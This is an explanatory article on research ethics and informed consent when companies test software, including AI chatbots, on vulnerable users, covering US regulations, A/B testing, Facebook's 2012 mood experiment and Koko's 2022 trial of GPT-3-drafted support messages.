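# Research ethics and informed consent when experimental AI is tested on vulnerable people

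## What counts as research on people, and who has to ask for consent

Research ethics is the body of principles, laws and review procedures that govern studies on human beings. Its central requirement is informed consent, which means that people freely agree to take part, knowing the purpose, risks, benefits and alternatives, and may withdraw. The main US regulation dates from 1991 and applies mostly to research that the federal government conducts or pays for. Companies now run experiments on the people who use their software, including chatbots that people turn to when they are ill, frightened or grieving. The regulation does not cover most of these experiments.

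Two organizations that test a new version of the same chatbot, built to comfort people in distress, on the same users can face different federal rules. A university using a federal grant must first submit its plan to an institutional review board (IRB), a committee that reviews research on people. It must then get each user's informed consent, unless the board waives that requirement. Under federal research law, a start-up with private money that makes no medical claims for the chatbot can release the new version to half its users without review, and it does not have to ask them first or tell them afterwards. Some states and the European Union now add duties of their own.

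### The Belmont principles

The US rules took shape after the Tuskegee study, in which government researchers tracked untreated syphilis in poor, rural Black men and kept effective treatment from them long after it became generally available. In 1974 Congress created a commission to work out researchers' duties to the people they study. The commission's *Belmont Report* (1979), published by the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), rests on three principles. Respect for persons means letting people decide for themselves and protecting those who are less able to. Beneficence means doing no harm and seeking the most benefit for the least risk. Justice means sharing the burdens and benefits of research fairly, so that researchers do not keep choosing subjects from the groups easiest to reach or manipulate.

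The commission also distinguished research from practice. Practice, for a doctor or therapist, means doing something solely for the good of the patient, with a reasonable expectation that it will work. Research means testing a hypothesis to reach conclusions that apply more widely. A treatment does not become research merely by being new, although the commission thought that radically new procedures should be formally studied early. Its general rule was that an activity with any element of research requires review.

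A software update does not fit well under either practice or research. If a company rewrites its chatbot's replies to keep people subscribed, the change is not practice, because it is not made solely for the user's good. It is not research either, unless someone sets out to learn something from it. The commission did not try to settle such cases. In a footnote, it declined to make any policy on "social experimentation" and left the problem to a successor body.

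Linnet Taylor defines experiments much more broadly. In *AI Lacks Ethic Checks for Human Experimentation*, an essay in Issues in Science and Technology, she argues that developers of generative AI (software that composes new text or images) are experimenting on the whole public, with no formal mechanism for weighing the harm. She traces the habit to software that its makers treat as a "continual beta", never finished and always under observation. Her use of the word is too broad by the commission's definitions, because releasing an untested product may be reckless but is not in itself research. Her complaint is stronger where a company splits its users into groups and compares them, because the company then has a hypothesis and a method for testing it.

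### How the Common Rule defines research and its subjects

The Common Rule is the federal regulation that put the Belmont principles into force. HHS and 15 other departments and agencies adopted it in 1991 and revised it heavily in 2017, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Federal Policy for the Protection of Human Research Subjects (Common Rule)* (2026). Its scope depends on two definitions in *Protection of Human Subjects* (2021), part of the Code of Federal Regulations.

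Research is "a systematic investigation", including testing and evaluation, "designed to develop or contribute to generalizable knowledge". A human subject is a living individual about whom an investigator either gathers information through intervention or interaction and then studies it, or obtains, uses or generates identifiable private information. Intervention includes physical procedures, such as drawing blood, and any manipulation of people's surroundings for research purposes, so changing a chatbot's replies to someone to see what happens would qualify.

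Whether a product test meets the definition of research depends mostly on the word "generalizable". A team that only wants to know which of two greetings its own users prefer can argue that it is learning only about its product. That argument is harder to make if the team wants to find out how people in distress respond to machine-written sympathy. The regulation excludes journalism and similar scholarship, public health surveillance, criminal investigation, and national security operations from the definition, but it does not exclude commercial product testing. Most product tests fall outside the rule because of who pays for them, as discussed below.

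### What consent has to include, and when a board can waive it

Section 46.116 of the Code of Federal Regulations (2019) contains the consent requirements. Before involving anyone, the investigator must explain:

- that this is research, what it is for, how long it lasts, what will happen, and which parts are experimental;
- the foreseeable risks and discomforts;
- the benefits that the subject or others may reasonably expect;
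- any other treatment or course of action that might suit the subject better;
- how far the researchers will keep records confidential;
- if the study carries more than minimal risk, what compensation or treatment is available for an injury;
- whom to contact with questions or about an injury;
- that taking part is voluntary, and that refusing or stopping carries no penalty;
- whether the researchers might strip names from the data and reuse it in later studies.

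Researchers asking for consent must present the key information first, in language the person can understand, and allow enough time and opportunity to discuss it. The consent form may not contain wording that makes subjects give up legal rights or releases the researchers from liability for negligence. Ordinary terms of service would fail several of these requirements, because they often limit the company's liability and seldom describe any particular experiment.

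An IRB can waive consent altogether, or approve a version with parts left out. To do so it must find, and document, that all five of these conditions hold:

1. The research involves no more than minimal risk to the subjects.
2. The researchers could not practicably carry it out without the waiver.
3. If the research uses identifiable information or biological samples, they could not practicably do it with anonymous ones.
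4. The waiver will not harm the subjects' rights and welfare.
5. Whenever appropriate, subjects will get additional pertinent information afterwards.

Minimal risk means that the probability and size of the likely harm or discomfort are no greater than what people ordinarily meet in daily life or in routine physical or psychological examinations. This is probably the hardest condition to meet when testing a chatbot on distressed people. The definition doesn't specify whose daily life to use for the comparison. A clumsy chatbot reply is a minor matter for most adults on most days, but it may be more serious for someone deciding whether to seek help that night.

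The second condition invites abuse, because a study is nearly always easier to run without asking. The Belmont Report anticipated this. It allows researchers to withhold some information to get a valid result, but only if this is truly necessary, no undisclosed risk is more than minimal, and there is an adequate plan, where appropriate, for debriefing participants, which means telling them afterwards what was done and why. It asks reviewers to distinguish cases where disclosure would ruin the study from those where it would merely inconvenience the researchers.

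The institutional review board (IRB) that makes these judgments has some independence. Under the Code of Federal Regulations, it must have at least five members, including a non-scientist and someone with no other tie to the institution. Members with a conflicting interest in a project may not help review it, except to supply information the board requests. Under this rule, a product manager could not approve a test of her own feature.

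Some studies are exempt from most of these requirements, and two of the exemptions matter for AI. One covers "benign behavioral interventions" on adults, which must be brief, harmless, painless and unlikely to have lasting ill effects. The researchers must also have no reason to think people would find them offensive or embarrassing. The regulation's examples are playing an online game and solving puzzles against background noise, which are very different from emotional support for people in crisis. Subjects must still agree beforehand to take part, and if the study deceives them about its nature or purpose, they must have agreed to that too.

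The other exemption covers secondary research, meaning new analysis of existing information. A university team can analyze a company's records without the subjects' consent if it notes nothing that identifies them, does not contact them and does not try to re-identify them. So a company may run an experiment that no board has reviewed, and academics may then lawfully study the results.

### Who has to follow the rules

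The Common Rule applies to research that a participating federal agency conducts, supports or otherwise regulates. Federal funding matters more than the kind of institution, so a start-up that tests its chatbot under a federal research grant is covered, while a university study with no federal support may not be. Many universities still hold all their studies to the same standard. An institution doing covered, non-exempt research with federal support must give the agency a written assurance that it will comply with the rule. It must also certify that an IRB has approved the study, and it may not start the study until the agency has that certification.

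A study can also come under federal rules through the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates drugs and medical devices in the United States. The FDA's own regulations on consent and review boards apply to clinical studies of the products it oversees, whoever pays for them. A federally funded study of a medical device may therefore have to satisfy both these regulations and the Common Rule. In 2016, Congress told HHS to make the two consistent as far as possible. The FDA proposed a rule to do this in 2022 but, according to the Congressional Research Service, had not finalized it by April 2026. A separate final rule, issued by the FDA in December 2023, closed one gap by letting boards waive or alter consent for minimal-risk clinical studies on much the same conditions as under the Common Rule.

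Drug and device makers routinely go through ethics review, often using commercial IRBs, which review studies for a fee, as the law firm Ropes & Gray (2026) notes. A software company running an ordinary product test usually has neither a federal grant nor an FDA-regulated product. In that case, the Common Rule does not apply, even if the test meets the rule's definitions of research and human subject and the users are the people the Belmont principles were meant to protect.

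The rule may soon change. HHS said in its *Statement of Regulatory Priorities for Fiscal Year 2026* that it was considering a revision that would, among other things, expand the exemptions for some low-risk research. Allison Gill (2026) reported in *Trump Plans to Redefine Informed Consent for Human Research Subjects*, a sharply critical newsletter piece, that the planned rule would also change the definition of "undue influence", a term that matters a good deal for vulnerable subjects. HHS had not published the wording when she wrote in September 2026, so it was too early to tell whether the change would weaken protection or only tidy the language. Neither source describes a plan to extend the rule to privately funded product tests.

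### When a chatbot is a medical device

Whether a product is a medical device depends mainly on what it is for and what its makers claim it does, and using AI does not make it one. UMass Lowell explains this in *Human Subjects Research Involving Artificial Intelligence*, its guidance for researchers, which draws on FDA policy, including FDA's January 2026 document on wellness products. Software that diagnoses, monitors, treats or prevents a disease is likely to be a device, while low-risk software that only encourages a healthy lifestyle is a "general wellness" product and usually is not.

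The university's example is a chatbot that gives healthy college students general suggestions about stress, sleep, exercise and mindfulness. It does not assess anyone for depression or recommend treatment, so it probably counts as a wellness product. It would no longer count as one if the developer advertised it as a treatment for depression. A team that designs a study to see whether its chatbot treats a disorder has, in effect, declared a medical purpose, even if it calls the chatbot "educational" or "wellness." This also applies to software that a student wrote and nobody sells.

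If a study is a clinical investigation of a device, the approval it needs depends on how much risk the device poses. For a significant-risk device, researchers need FDA to approve an investigational device exemption before they begin. For a nonsignificant-risk device, the IRB makes the risk determination, and researchers do not have to apply to FDA first. Some device studies are exempt from these rules. UMass Lowell warns researchers that "minimal risk" under the Common Rule does not establish that a device is nonsignificant-risk, and that a minimal-risk study can still involve an investigational device.

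These rules give companies a reason to avoid medical language. A start-up that claims to treat anxiety must follow FDA's rules for its trials, while a competitor offering "a friend to talk to" may not have to, though both may attract the same anxious people. A general-purpose assistant can stay outside the device rules no matter how many of its users confide in it.

### Vulnerability as a list and as a condition

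Under section 46.111(b) of the Common Rule, when some or all of the subjects are likely to be vulnerable to coercion or undue influence, a board may approve the study only if it includes additional safeguards for their rights and welfare. The regulation names children, prisoners, people with impaired decision-making capacity, and people who are economically or educationally disadvantaged. *Vulnerable Populations*, a comparison by McKendree University, shows that the 2017 revision removed pregnant women and "mentally disabled persons" from the list and added people with impaired decision-making capacity. HHS has separate, more detailed rules for research on children, on prisoners, and on pregnant women, fetuses and newborns.

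The Belmont Report defines coercion as an overt threat of harm made to get someone to comply, and undue influence as an excessive or improper reward or other overture made for the same purpose. An offer that would be acceptable for most people can become undue influence when the person is especially vulnerable. If a desperate person has to click "I agree" on a consent screen to reach the only help available at that hour, the click is weak evidence that they wanted to join a study.

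A list of vulnerable groups is easy to administer but leaves some people out. It doesn't name adults in the first week after a bereavement or in the middle of a panic attack, although the words "such as" before the list allow a review board to include them. The Belmont Report is more flexible. It says people can lose some or all of their capacity for self-determination through illness, mental disability or circumstances that severely restrict their liberty, and that researchers should reassess from time to time whether a given person has that capacity. The University of Southern California's policy for researchers goes further, saying that most people may be vulnerable at some time, depending on the research, the situation and their own condition.

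Clinic staff can judge whether a patient is vulnerable because they meet the patient and take a history, and they can put off the consent conversation to a better day. The operator of a general-purpose chatbot has only an account and whatever the user types. The same person may ask for a soup recipe at noon and write about hopelessness at two in the morning. Many users never mention their age or diagnosis, and some lie about them. Software can scan messages for signs of distress, but it will miss some people and wrongly flag others. It also can't react until the person has written something, and by then the company has usually decided which version they get. The operator therefore can't reliably screen out vulnerable people in advance, which is the ordinary precaution in a risky study, so it is safer to assume that a large enough test includes some of them.

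### A/B tests, holdouts and staged rollouts

Software companies have three common ways of trying out a change on live users. One is the A/B test, which randomly gives users different versions of a product and compares what they do. Suppose a support chatbot has 10,000 users and the company has written a warmer style of reply. A program randomly assigns each account to a version, so about 5,000 people keep the old one, A, and about 5,000 get the new one, B. Users don't choose their version and usually aren't told about the test.

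Suppose 1,500 people in group A (30%) come back the next day, and 1,650 in group B (33%). Because people were assigned at random, the two groups should be alike in everything else (age, mood, reason for using the service), apart from chance differences. With groups this large, chance alone would produce a gap of three points or more only about once in 800 tries, so the company can be fairly confident that the warmer replies caused the extra visits. Medical researchers randomize patients for the same reason. People have long argued over whether a company needs consent to randomize its users, and the argument became public over an experiment at Facebook.

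Now suppose that 50 of the 10,000 users are in acute crisis that week. The coin toss puts about 25 of them in each group. If version B makes five of its 25 worse, it harms a fifth of the people with the most at stake, but only 0.1% of group B. The return rate will hardly change, and it may even rise if those five come back the next day because they feel worse. To have much chance of detecting the harm, the test would have to measure it directly and look separately at people in crisis.

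A holdout is a group that the company keeps on the old version after releasing a change, so that it can measure the effect over a longer period. Here the company might give B to 9,500 people and leave 500 on A for six months. Those 500 lose nothing important if the change is a new color scheme, but if it is a safety feature, they go without its protection for the full six months.

A staged rollout releases a change to a growing share of users, with checks between stages: 1% of accounts, then 10%, then half, then everyone. Its main purpose is to catch failures while few people are exposed, and it works well for crashes and obvious bugs. It is less likely to catch rare harms. In the example, the first stage is 100 people, and there is about a 60% chance that none of them is in crisis. The second stage, at 1,000 people, would include about five people in crisis. The company could pass both checks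 and still know almost nothing about how the new version affects the users it could hurt most.

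## Facebook's 2012 mood experiment and the dispute over A/B testing

For one week in January 2012, Facebook hid some emotional posts from users to find out whether this changed what they wrote. It did not tell the 689,003 users involved about the test. Adam Kramer, Jamie Guillory and Jeffrey Hancock published the results in June 2014 as *Experimental evidence of massive-scale emotional contagion through social networks* in the Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences (PNAS). Kramer worked at Facebook, and the other two were at Cornell University at the time of the study. Psychologists use "emotional contagion" to mean the spread of one person's mood to another.

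### What Facebook changed and what it measured

A Facebook user's friends usually write more than the user can read, so a ranking program picks which posts appear in the user's News Feed. For the experiment, Facebook added a filter that labeled a post positive if it contained at least one word from a list of positive words, and negative if it contained at least one from a list of negative words. One group saw fewer positive posts and another saw fewer negative ones. Each time the feed loaded, the filter had between a 10% and a 90% chance of leaving out any given post of that kind, depending on the user's account number. Hidden posts stayed on the friend's own page, and the filter did not affect private messages.

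Each group had its own control group, which lost a similar share of posts at random. The two controls had to differ because 46.8% of posts contained positive words and only 22.4% contained negative ones. Removing a tenth of the positive posts cut the whole feed by 4.68%, so the matching control group lost 4.68% of all its posts at random. Each of the four groups had about 155,000 people who posted at least once that week.

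The researchers then counted the positive and negative words in what these people posted. The differences from the control groups were tiny:

| Posts that Facebook reduced | Positive words in users' own posts | Negative words in users' own posts |
|---|---|---|
| Positive | down 0.1 percentage points (d = 0.02) | up 0.04 points (d = 0.001) |
| Negative | up 0.06 points (d = 0.008) | down 0.07 points (d = 0.02) |

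A fall of 0.1 points means one fewer positive word in every thousand. The d in brackets is Cohen's d, the difference between two groups divided by the usual spread between individuals. At d = 0.02, a randomly chosen person who had seen fewer positive posts would have a lower share of positive words than a randomly chosen control about 50.6% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. People who saw fewer positive posts also wrote 3.3% fewer words than their controls.

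These figures only measure word use, and the researchers did not ask anyone how they felt. A person might hold back a joke because friends seem subdued, without being any sadder. An average change of one word in a thousand could also mean either that everybody changed imperceptibly or that a few people changed a lot. The only requirement for inclusion the researchers described was viewing Facebook in English. They reported no screening for age or depression, and no separate results for people who were already unhappy.

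Kramer and his colleagues wrote that even an effect size of d = 0.001 would have corresponded to hundreds of thousands of emotional expressions a day on Facebook in early 2013, and they pointed to the importance for public health. That argument for publishing the study is hard to reconcile with the claim that its effects were too small to require consent.

### How the study escaped full ethics review

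Facebook was a private company spending its own money, so the Common Rule did not require it to seek review. Cornell's IRB decided that the project fell outside the university's program for protecting research subjects because Facebook had run the experiment for its own internal purposes. Under federal guidance, a university is generally "engaged" in research on people if its staff intervene with the subjects or obtain identifiable information about them. Cornell held that its researchers had done neither. But according to the paper's note on contributions, all three authors designed the research, and Kramer alone ran it and analyzed the data.

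Susan Fiske, who edited the paper for PNAS, told a reporter that the journal should not second-guess the relevant IRB. Her comment appears in a collection of documents at The Laboratorium (2014), a blog by the law professor James Grimmelmann. But Cornell's board had never judged whether the experiment was ethical, so PNAS had no ethical judgment to defer to.

The researchers wrote that the study was consistent with Facebook's Data Use Policy, which every user accepts when opening an account, and that this constituted informed consent. This is terms-of-service consent, the claim that accepting a product's general terms counts as agreeing to be experimented on. They argued mostly from privacy, reasoning that Facebook had used the data as its policy allowed because software counted the words and no researcher read anyone's posts. But Facebook had also changed what people saw, which the policy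 did not cover. The version in force in January 2012 did not contain the word "research". Facebook added it four months after the experiment, according to a Forbes headline in The Laboratorium's collection. Neither version described the study or its risks, or gave users a way to decline.

After the public outcry, Verma (2014), the journal's editor-in-chief, accepted in *Editorial Expression of Concern and Correction* that Facebook had no duty to follow the Common Rule and that the rule did not stop the researchers from using the data. He still called it "a matter of concern" that Facebook may not have fully followed the principles of obtaining consent and letting people opt out. The journal did not retract the paper. Puschmann and Bozdag (2014) recount in *Staking out the unclear ethical terrain of online social experiments* that Kramer apologized in a Facebook post for the distress the study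 had caused.

### The case for testing without asking

Michelle Meyer, a bioethicist and legal scholar, thinks much of the outrage rested on a mistake that she named the "A/B illusion" in *Two Cheers for Corporate Experimentation* (2015). People who make it judge it worse to randomly assign users to one of two versions than to give everybody one of those versions untested.

Her example, from an op-ed with the psychologist Christopher Chabris, is an employer that adds money to its staff's retirement savings. The chief executive suspects that low savers would save more if their annual letter told them what colleagues of the same age put aside. She could add this to everyone's letter without asking anyone, but if savings then rose, she wouldn't know whether the letter was the reason. She could find out by sending the new letter to a random half of the staff, but announcing the test beforehand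 would change how people behave and spoil the comparison.

The argument has five steps:

1. The company may give version A to everyone without asking.
2. It may also give version B to everyone without asking.
3. In a random test each person gets A or B, so nobody faces a risk that the company could not have imposed anyway.
4. Consent is missing from the test, but it would be equally missing from either release.
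5. The test produces knowledge that an untested release does not.

A/B tests can produce useful knowledge because hunches are often wrong. Pearson Education, a textbook and software company, drew criticism for randomly giving schools different versions of its teaching software, some of which displayed encouraging messages. Students who didn't see the messages attempted more problems. Had Pearson relied on instinct, it might have shown the messages to everyone.

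In *New York Times Op-Ed on the A/B Illusion* (2015), a follow-up to the op-ed, Meyer limits this argument to low-risk tests of how a company's practices affect the people subject to them, where asking for consent would ruin the results, not just be inconvenient. The people tested must also be among those who stand to benefit. Ryan Calo, a law professor, had objected that companies sometimes experiment to get more money out of their customers, and Meyer replied that her argument does not cover such tests. She also favors having people outside the project review experiments done without consent, and telling the subjects afterwards.

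The Facebook study falls within some of these limits. There was already a theory that friends' happy posts make people feel worse by comparison, and the evidence on how moods spread through networks was disputed. Meyer argues that a company with inconclusive evidence that its product is hurting people has a responsibility to find out whether it is. People who saw fewer happy posts wrote slightly fewer positive words, which counts against the theory.

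### Do people dislike experiments, or what is in them?

Meyer, Heck and colleagues (2019), in *Objecting to experiments that compare two unobjectionable policies or treatments*, looked for the A/B illusion in 16 studies with 5,873 people. Most were US residents recruited online, and some were staff of a large health system. Each person read a short story about one decision (adopting policy A, adopting policy B, or running a randomized experiment to compare the two) and rated that decision from 1 (very inappropriate) to 5 (very appropriate). The stories did not mention whether anyone would ask for consent.

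In the first study, a hospital director wanted to prevent infections by reminding doctors of standard safety precautions. Printing the precautions on doctors' badges scored 3.93 on average, and putting them on posters scored 4.35. Randomly assigning patients to a doctor with the badge or a room with the poster scored 2.74, a large drop of about 0.9 standard deviations from the badge and 1.3 from the poster. Across six other subjects, including genetic testing and teachers' well-being, the average gap was a moderate 0.44 standard deviations. A seventh, basic income, showed no clear difference. Health professionals disliked the experiments about as much as the public did, and neither education nor scientific knowledge made much difference.

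People's explanations were inconsistent in the way Meyer had predicted. In the four experiments where the researchers classified the comments, 18% of people who read about a test complained that nobody had asked or told the people affected. Fewer than 1% of people who read about a policy made that complaint, although nobody in the policy stories had asked either.

*Critical Condition* (Mislavsky, Dietvorst and Simonsohn, 2019) reached the opposite conclusion, that people dislike an experiment no more than they dislike the worst policy it tests. The paper reported six studies of corporate policies and experiments. When people accepted all the policies being tested, they also accepted the experiment, even if it involved deception, unequal outcomes and no consent. When they found one of the policies unacceptable, they objected to the experiment too, but less than to the policy itself.

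The same three researchers also questioned the statistics in the 2019 paper. *Experimentation Aversion* (Dietvorst, Mislavsky and Simonsohn, 2019) gives the example of a dessert made with either dairy or peanuts. If 30% of people can't eat one and a different 30% can't eat the other, each dessert is a problem for 30%, but assigning them at random is a problem for 60%, even if nobody objects to experiments themselves. The retirement-plan story in the 2019 data fits this pattern well. About 19% of readers objected to each policy and 37% objected to the test, close to the sum of the two. Dietvorst and colleagues then reanalyzed seven of the nine topics, using an estimate of the correlation between a person's ratings of policies A and B. The experiments scored 3.48 on average, and people's less-liked policies scored 3.44.

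The critics had other objections to the two medical scenarios they did not reanalyze. In the infection scenario, for instance, only participants who read about the experiment learned that the director had two life-saving reminders available and was giving each patient just one. The original researchers did not accept that their analysis had a problem.

To settle this, *Objecting to experiments even while approving of the policies or treatments* (Heck, Chabris and colleagues, 2020) had each participant rate all three options. The study used five of the stories and included 1,955 people. In every story except the one about self-driving cars, people rated the test below even their own less-liked policy. For retirement plans, the test scored 3.36 and the less-liked policy 3.77. Overall, 24% of people objected to the test but to neither policy. The test ranked as the worst of the three options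 for 44% of people and as the best for 37%.

So some people have an aversion to experiments as such, though most did not show it by that strict measure. These studies can't settle whether companies ought to ask for consent. They were also about imagined decisions, mostly low-stakes ones, and none of the participants had just found out they had been in a test.

### Where the argument fails for people in distress

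The first two steps of Meyer's argument assume that the company may give either version to everyone. That is true only if each version is acceptable for every person who might get it, not just harmless on average. Peanuts are harmless to most dinner guests, but a caterer still has to ask about allergies before serving them, even if the guests who get them are chosen at random.

Suppose the support chatbot from the previous section has 10,000 users, 50 of whom are in acute crisis. The new version, B, makes one in five people in crisis worse, and the old version, A, makes nobody worse. Releasing B to everyone would harm about ten people, testing it on half would harm about five, and keeping A would harm none. Meyer's argument is convincing if the company would otherwise have released B to everyone, because the test halves the harm. If the company would have kept A, the test harms about five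 people whom A would not have harmed.

Meyer writes that if users are vulnerable, we should be just as worried about companies imposing untested products on them as about companies testing those products. This seems right, but it is a reason to be stricter about untested releases, and it doesn't make the test acceptable. The argument also fails if the company already has good reason to think one version is safer. That may be the case when a company withholds a protective feature from a control group, as TikTok later did.

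The test may also fail to produce the promised knowledge. If the company counts only words or return visits, it will probably miss harm to people in crisis, who then bear the risk without the company learning anything that could help them.

The fourth step, that consent is equally missing either way, is also open to dispute. The Scientific American essay *Did Facebook's Mood Experiment Violate Research Ethics?* argues that people can reasonably regard being experimented on without their consent as a harm in itself. Meyer could reply that an imposed policy ignores their wishes just as much, but when everyone gets the same new version, users can compare notes, complain together or leave. In a hidden test, people don't know that others are seeing something different, so they find it much harder to object.

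Researchers can study sensitive subjects without hidden tests. Good Authority, a politics site, suggested that Facebook could have invited users to volunteer. Volunteers may differ from other users, but Facebook had plenty of users to recruit from. *An Overview of Innovative Approaches to Support Timely and Agile Health Communication* describes the risk of most A/B tests as minimal, but recommends that researchers studying sensitive topics consider using a site they control, where they can ask for consent or debrief people at the end.

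### Grimmelmann's case against the experiment

Grimmelmann, then at the University of Maryland, started from the duties of researchers. In *The Law and Ethics of Experiments on Social Media Users* (2015), he asked whether such experiments are research on people, what it would take to get users' consent, and who should review them. According to AcaWiki's summary, he concluded that the experiments were research on people, and that accepting the terms of service was not informed consent because users had no chance to opt out. He also found that Facebook had included minors without their parents' agreement and had not debriefed anyone, and that no qualifying board had approved the work. He wanted the Common Rule to cover corporate research on social media users, and he thought that experimenting on customers without telling them could be a deceptive trade practice.

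Grimmelmann worried most urgently about "IRB laundering", in which a regulated institution avoids review and consent by handing enough of a study to an unregulated one. If other universities adopted Cornell's reasoning, a professor could help design a risky experiment, let a company run it and publish the results, without any board examining the risks. This is his strongest point, and it does not depend on whether the Facebook experiment hurt anyone.

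Grimmelmann also argued that the experiment was illegal. A 2002 Maryland law, House Bill 917, applies the federal rules to research on people regardless of who funds it. In September 2014, he and his colleague Leslie Meltzer Henry wrote to the state's attorney general accusing Facebook of breaking the law. They accused OkCupid of the same violation because the dating site had told some pairs of users they were good matches when its program predicted the opposite. MediaPost reported their argument that the law required the companies to describe their experiments, disclose the risks and let people opt out. Both companies denied wrongdoing, according to the University of Maryland's *Was Facebook's Secret Experiment Illegal?*. Grimmelmann wrote in *Illegal, Immoral, and Mood-Altering* (2014) that the law required consent and review, but "we aren't saying that companies shouldn't do experiments."

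Critics replied that this would catch far too much. Techdirt, a technology news site, warned that basic experiments and product changes in all sorts of industries would risk breaking the law. This overstates the risk for product changes, since a company that changes something without studying the effect is not doing research. The worry is more serious for experiments, because a company may run many trivial tests, and some could count as research if the company learns something general about people from them. The federal rules let a board waive consent when the risk is minimal, but somebody would still have to review the test.

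Meyer's work suggests that if the law burdens companies that measure the effects of a change, but not companies that release it to everyone without measuring, some companies will stop measuring. Meyer and colleagues warn that decision-makers who expect objections may skip the experiment or run it in secret. This is a drawback of Grimmelmann's approach. A rule based on risk would reduce it, because a company would need review before making a dangerous change to a product for vulnerable people, whether or not it planned to study the results.

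The two are closer on what Facebook should have done in 2012 than their arguments suggest. In *How an IRB Could Have Legitimately Approved the Facebook Experiment*, Meyer defended the study as one that a board could have allowed. But she also argued, in a co-written Nature article, that the researchers should have sought review voluntarily and debriefed the users. Facebook announced changes to its research practices in October 2014. In *Facebook Announces New Research Policies*, Meyer (2014) attributed them to the public outrage. Debriefing, at least, would not have affected the study's results, because a message to the 689,003 users after the week ended could not have changed what they had already written.

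## Koko: AI-written peer support and a trial on people in crisis

Koko is a free online service, run by a US nonprofit of the same name, where people who are struggling exchange short anonymous messages of support. It ran two tests on its users in 2022. In August and September it randomly gave people in crisis either a standard hotline referral or a one-minute exercise. In October it offered volunteers replies written by GPT-3, an OpenAI language model, to send to people who had asked for help. Most of Koko's users had come because something was wrong, whereas Facebook had experimented on the general public, which was bound to include some unhappy people. The October test became public first and caused the bigger scandal.

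### How the peer support works

Koko users communicate with each other only through a chatbot called KokoBot, as Koko co-founder Robert Morris explains in *Towards an Artificially Empathic Conversational Agent for Mental Health Applications* (2018). A user describes a stressful situation and the negative thoughts that go with it in at most 950 characters. The bot passes this to another user who has agreed to help and who answers in at most 600 characters. The person who asked then rates the answer "good", "ok" or "bad". The helpers are not counselors. Software and human moderators look for abuse and signs of crisis, and Koko refers people who may harm themselves to crisis services.

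Many Koko users both ask for help and give it. When a reporter tried the service for Vice's *Startup Uses AI Chatbot to Provide Mental Health Counseling* (2023), the bot recorded the reporter's problem and then asked the reporter to answer someone else's post in the meantime. It offered a few stock openings, such as "Sorry to hear this", for the helper to build on. On the chat platform Discord, Koko promised to connect people with "real people who truly get you". In a 2017 survey of 496 users, the average age was 18. New Scientist's *Mental health service criticised for experiment with AI chatbot* (2023) reports, citing Koko's website, that most of the service's more than two million users were adolescents.

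### What GPT-3 added

In October 2022, Koko offered some helpers a complete reply instead of a stock opening. GPT-3 wrote the reply to fit the post, and the helper could edit, send or reject it, according to Gizmodo's *A Mental Health App Tested ChatGPT on Its Users*. The headline wrongly names ChatGPT, which OpenAI did not release until the end of November. In a demonstration Morris posted online, GPT-3 drafted a reply to someone who was having a hard time becoming a better person. The draft began "I hear you" and ended "But you're not alone."

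Morris announced the results on January 6, 2023, in a Twitter thread that began "We provided mental health support to about 4,000 people". Helpers had used GPT-3 on about 30,000 messages. Recipients rated these messages "significantly higher" than those people had written on their own (p < .001), and response times fell by half, to well under a minute. Koko had nevertheless withdrawn the feature after a few days.

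Koko published no paper or data with the thread. Morris told NBC News that he had no official data to share, according to *A Mental Health Tech Company ran an AI Experiment on Real Users* (2023). So people outside Koko can't tell how big the difference in ratings was, how many messages people rated, or how many drafts the helpers changed. The p-value is little help, because with enough messages even a trivial difference would produce one that low. It means that, if people liked both kinds of message equally, chance would produce a difference this large less than once in 1,000 tries. If recipients had rated 30,000 messages of each kind and called about 60% of them good, a gap of 1.3 percentage points would have been enough to reach that p-value.

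The comparison may not have been fair either. Helpers chose whether to use GPT-3, so those who did, or the posts they used it for, may have differed from the rest. Morris reported no random assignment and no measure of whether recipients felt better or worse afterwards.

Morris described the humans as "supervising the AI". But a helper who answers in well under a minute has little time to read a stranger's post and the AI's draft and consider whether the draft fits. He told Vice that he came to recognize messages that the helper had left "largely unedited".

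Koko's claim about ratings is still plausible. Scientific American's *AI Chatbots Could Help Provide Therapy, but Caution Is Needed* describes a study by Tim Althoff and colleagues, published in January 2023, in which peer supporters wrote messages with help from an empathetic chatbot. Nearly half the recipients preferred these messages to ones written by humans alone, and they rated them 20% more empathetic. Unlike Koko's figures, these results appeared in a journal where other researchers could examine them.

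### Who knew that a machine was writing

The dispute over disclosure began with one sentence in Morris's thread: "Once people learned the messages were co-created by a machine, it didn't work." Many readers took this to mean that Koko had hidden the AI's role from its users and revealed it later. The thread got more than eight million views.

The helpers knew the most about the AI. Graber-Stiehl (2023) reported in Nature that each draft came with a disclaimer that began "I'm just a robot". However, the helpers did not know that GPT-3 now wrote the drafts.

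Recipients saw the notification "Someone replied to your post! (written in collaboration with Koko Bot)". The label appeared whenever a helper had used GPT-3, according to the nonprofit's statement, Koko's *Can harnessing AI help improve well being* (2023), which Morris posted. He also told reporters that Koko explained the idea to users when they joined, but their articles do not include the wording.

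It is unclear how recipients understood the label "In collaboration with Koko Bot". They already knew Koko Bot as the program that carried their messages and suggested openings like "I've been there", so the label could mean that a person had started from one of those openings or had sent a reply written entirely by software. Grohol (2023), a psychologist who writes about online mental health, called the wording cryptic in *Koko Used GPT-3 AI Without Informed Consent from Users*.

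An earlier experiment gives some reason to think that a clearer label would have changed the ratings. In January 2018 Koko told about a third of 1,284 new users that the first reply they received came from a robot, though other users had written all the replies. Among users who thought a person had written the reply, 60.6% rated it "good", compared with 51.6% of those who thought it came from a robot, according to Morris's 2018 paper. In 2022, however, the messages with the label scored higher than the ones without. Perhaps GPT-3 wrote well enough to overcome the prejudice, or perhaps many people didn't realize what the label meant. Koko's figures aren't enough to tell which explanation is right.

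Morris began correcting the thread the day after he posted it. He wrote that Koko had not been pairing people up to chat with GPT-3 without their knowledge, and that he could have worded his first tweet better. In tweets quoted by Canadian Healthcare Technology's *Furor over use of ChatGPT in mental healthcare* (2023), he added, "This feature was opt-in. Everyone knew about the feature when it was live." He told Gizmodo that the "people" who learned about the machine were himself and his team. New Scientist revised its article to include his account of the label.

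The test was "opt-in" for the helpers, but recipients could avoid it only by leaving the message unread, as Morris acknowledged to NBC. The claim that "everyone knew" is about what thousands of anonymous people understood, and Grohol pointed out that an objective researcher would have no way to back it up.

The correction also undermines the thread's most repeated finding. If the "people" were Koko's own staff, the thread contains no evidence that users stopped liking the messages once they learned a machine was involved. The finding was an impression Morris and his colleagues formed while using their own product. He later described it that way in Fast Company Middle East's *People are using AI for therapy*, saying of machine-written support, "I don't feel supported."

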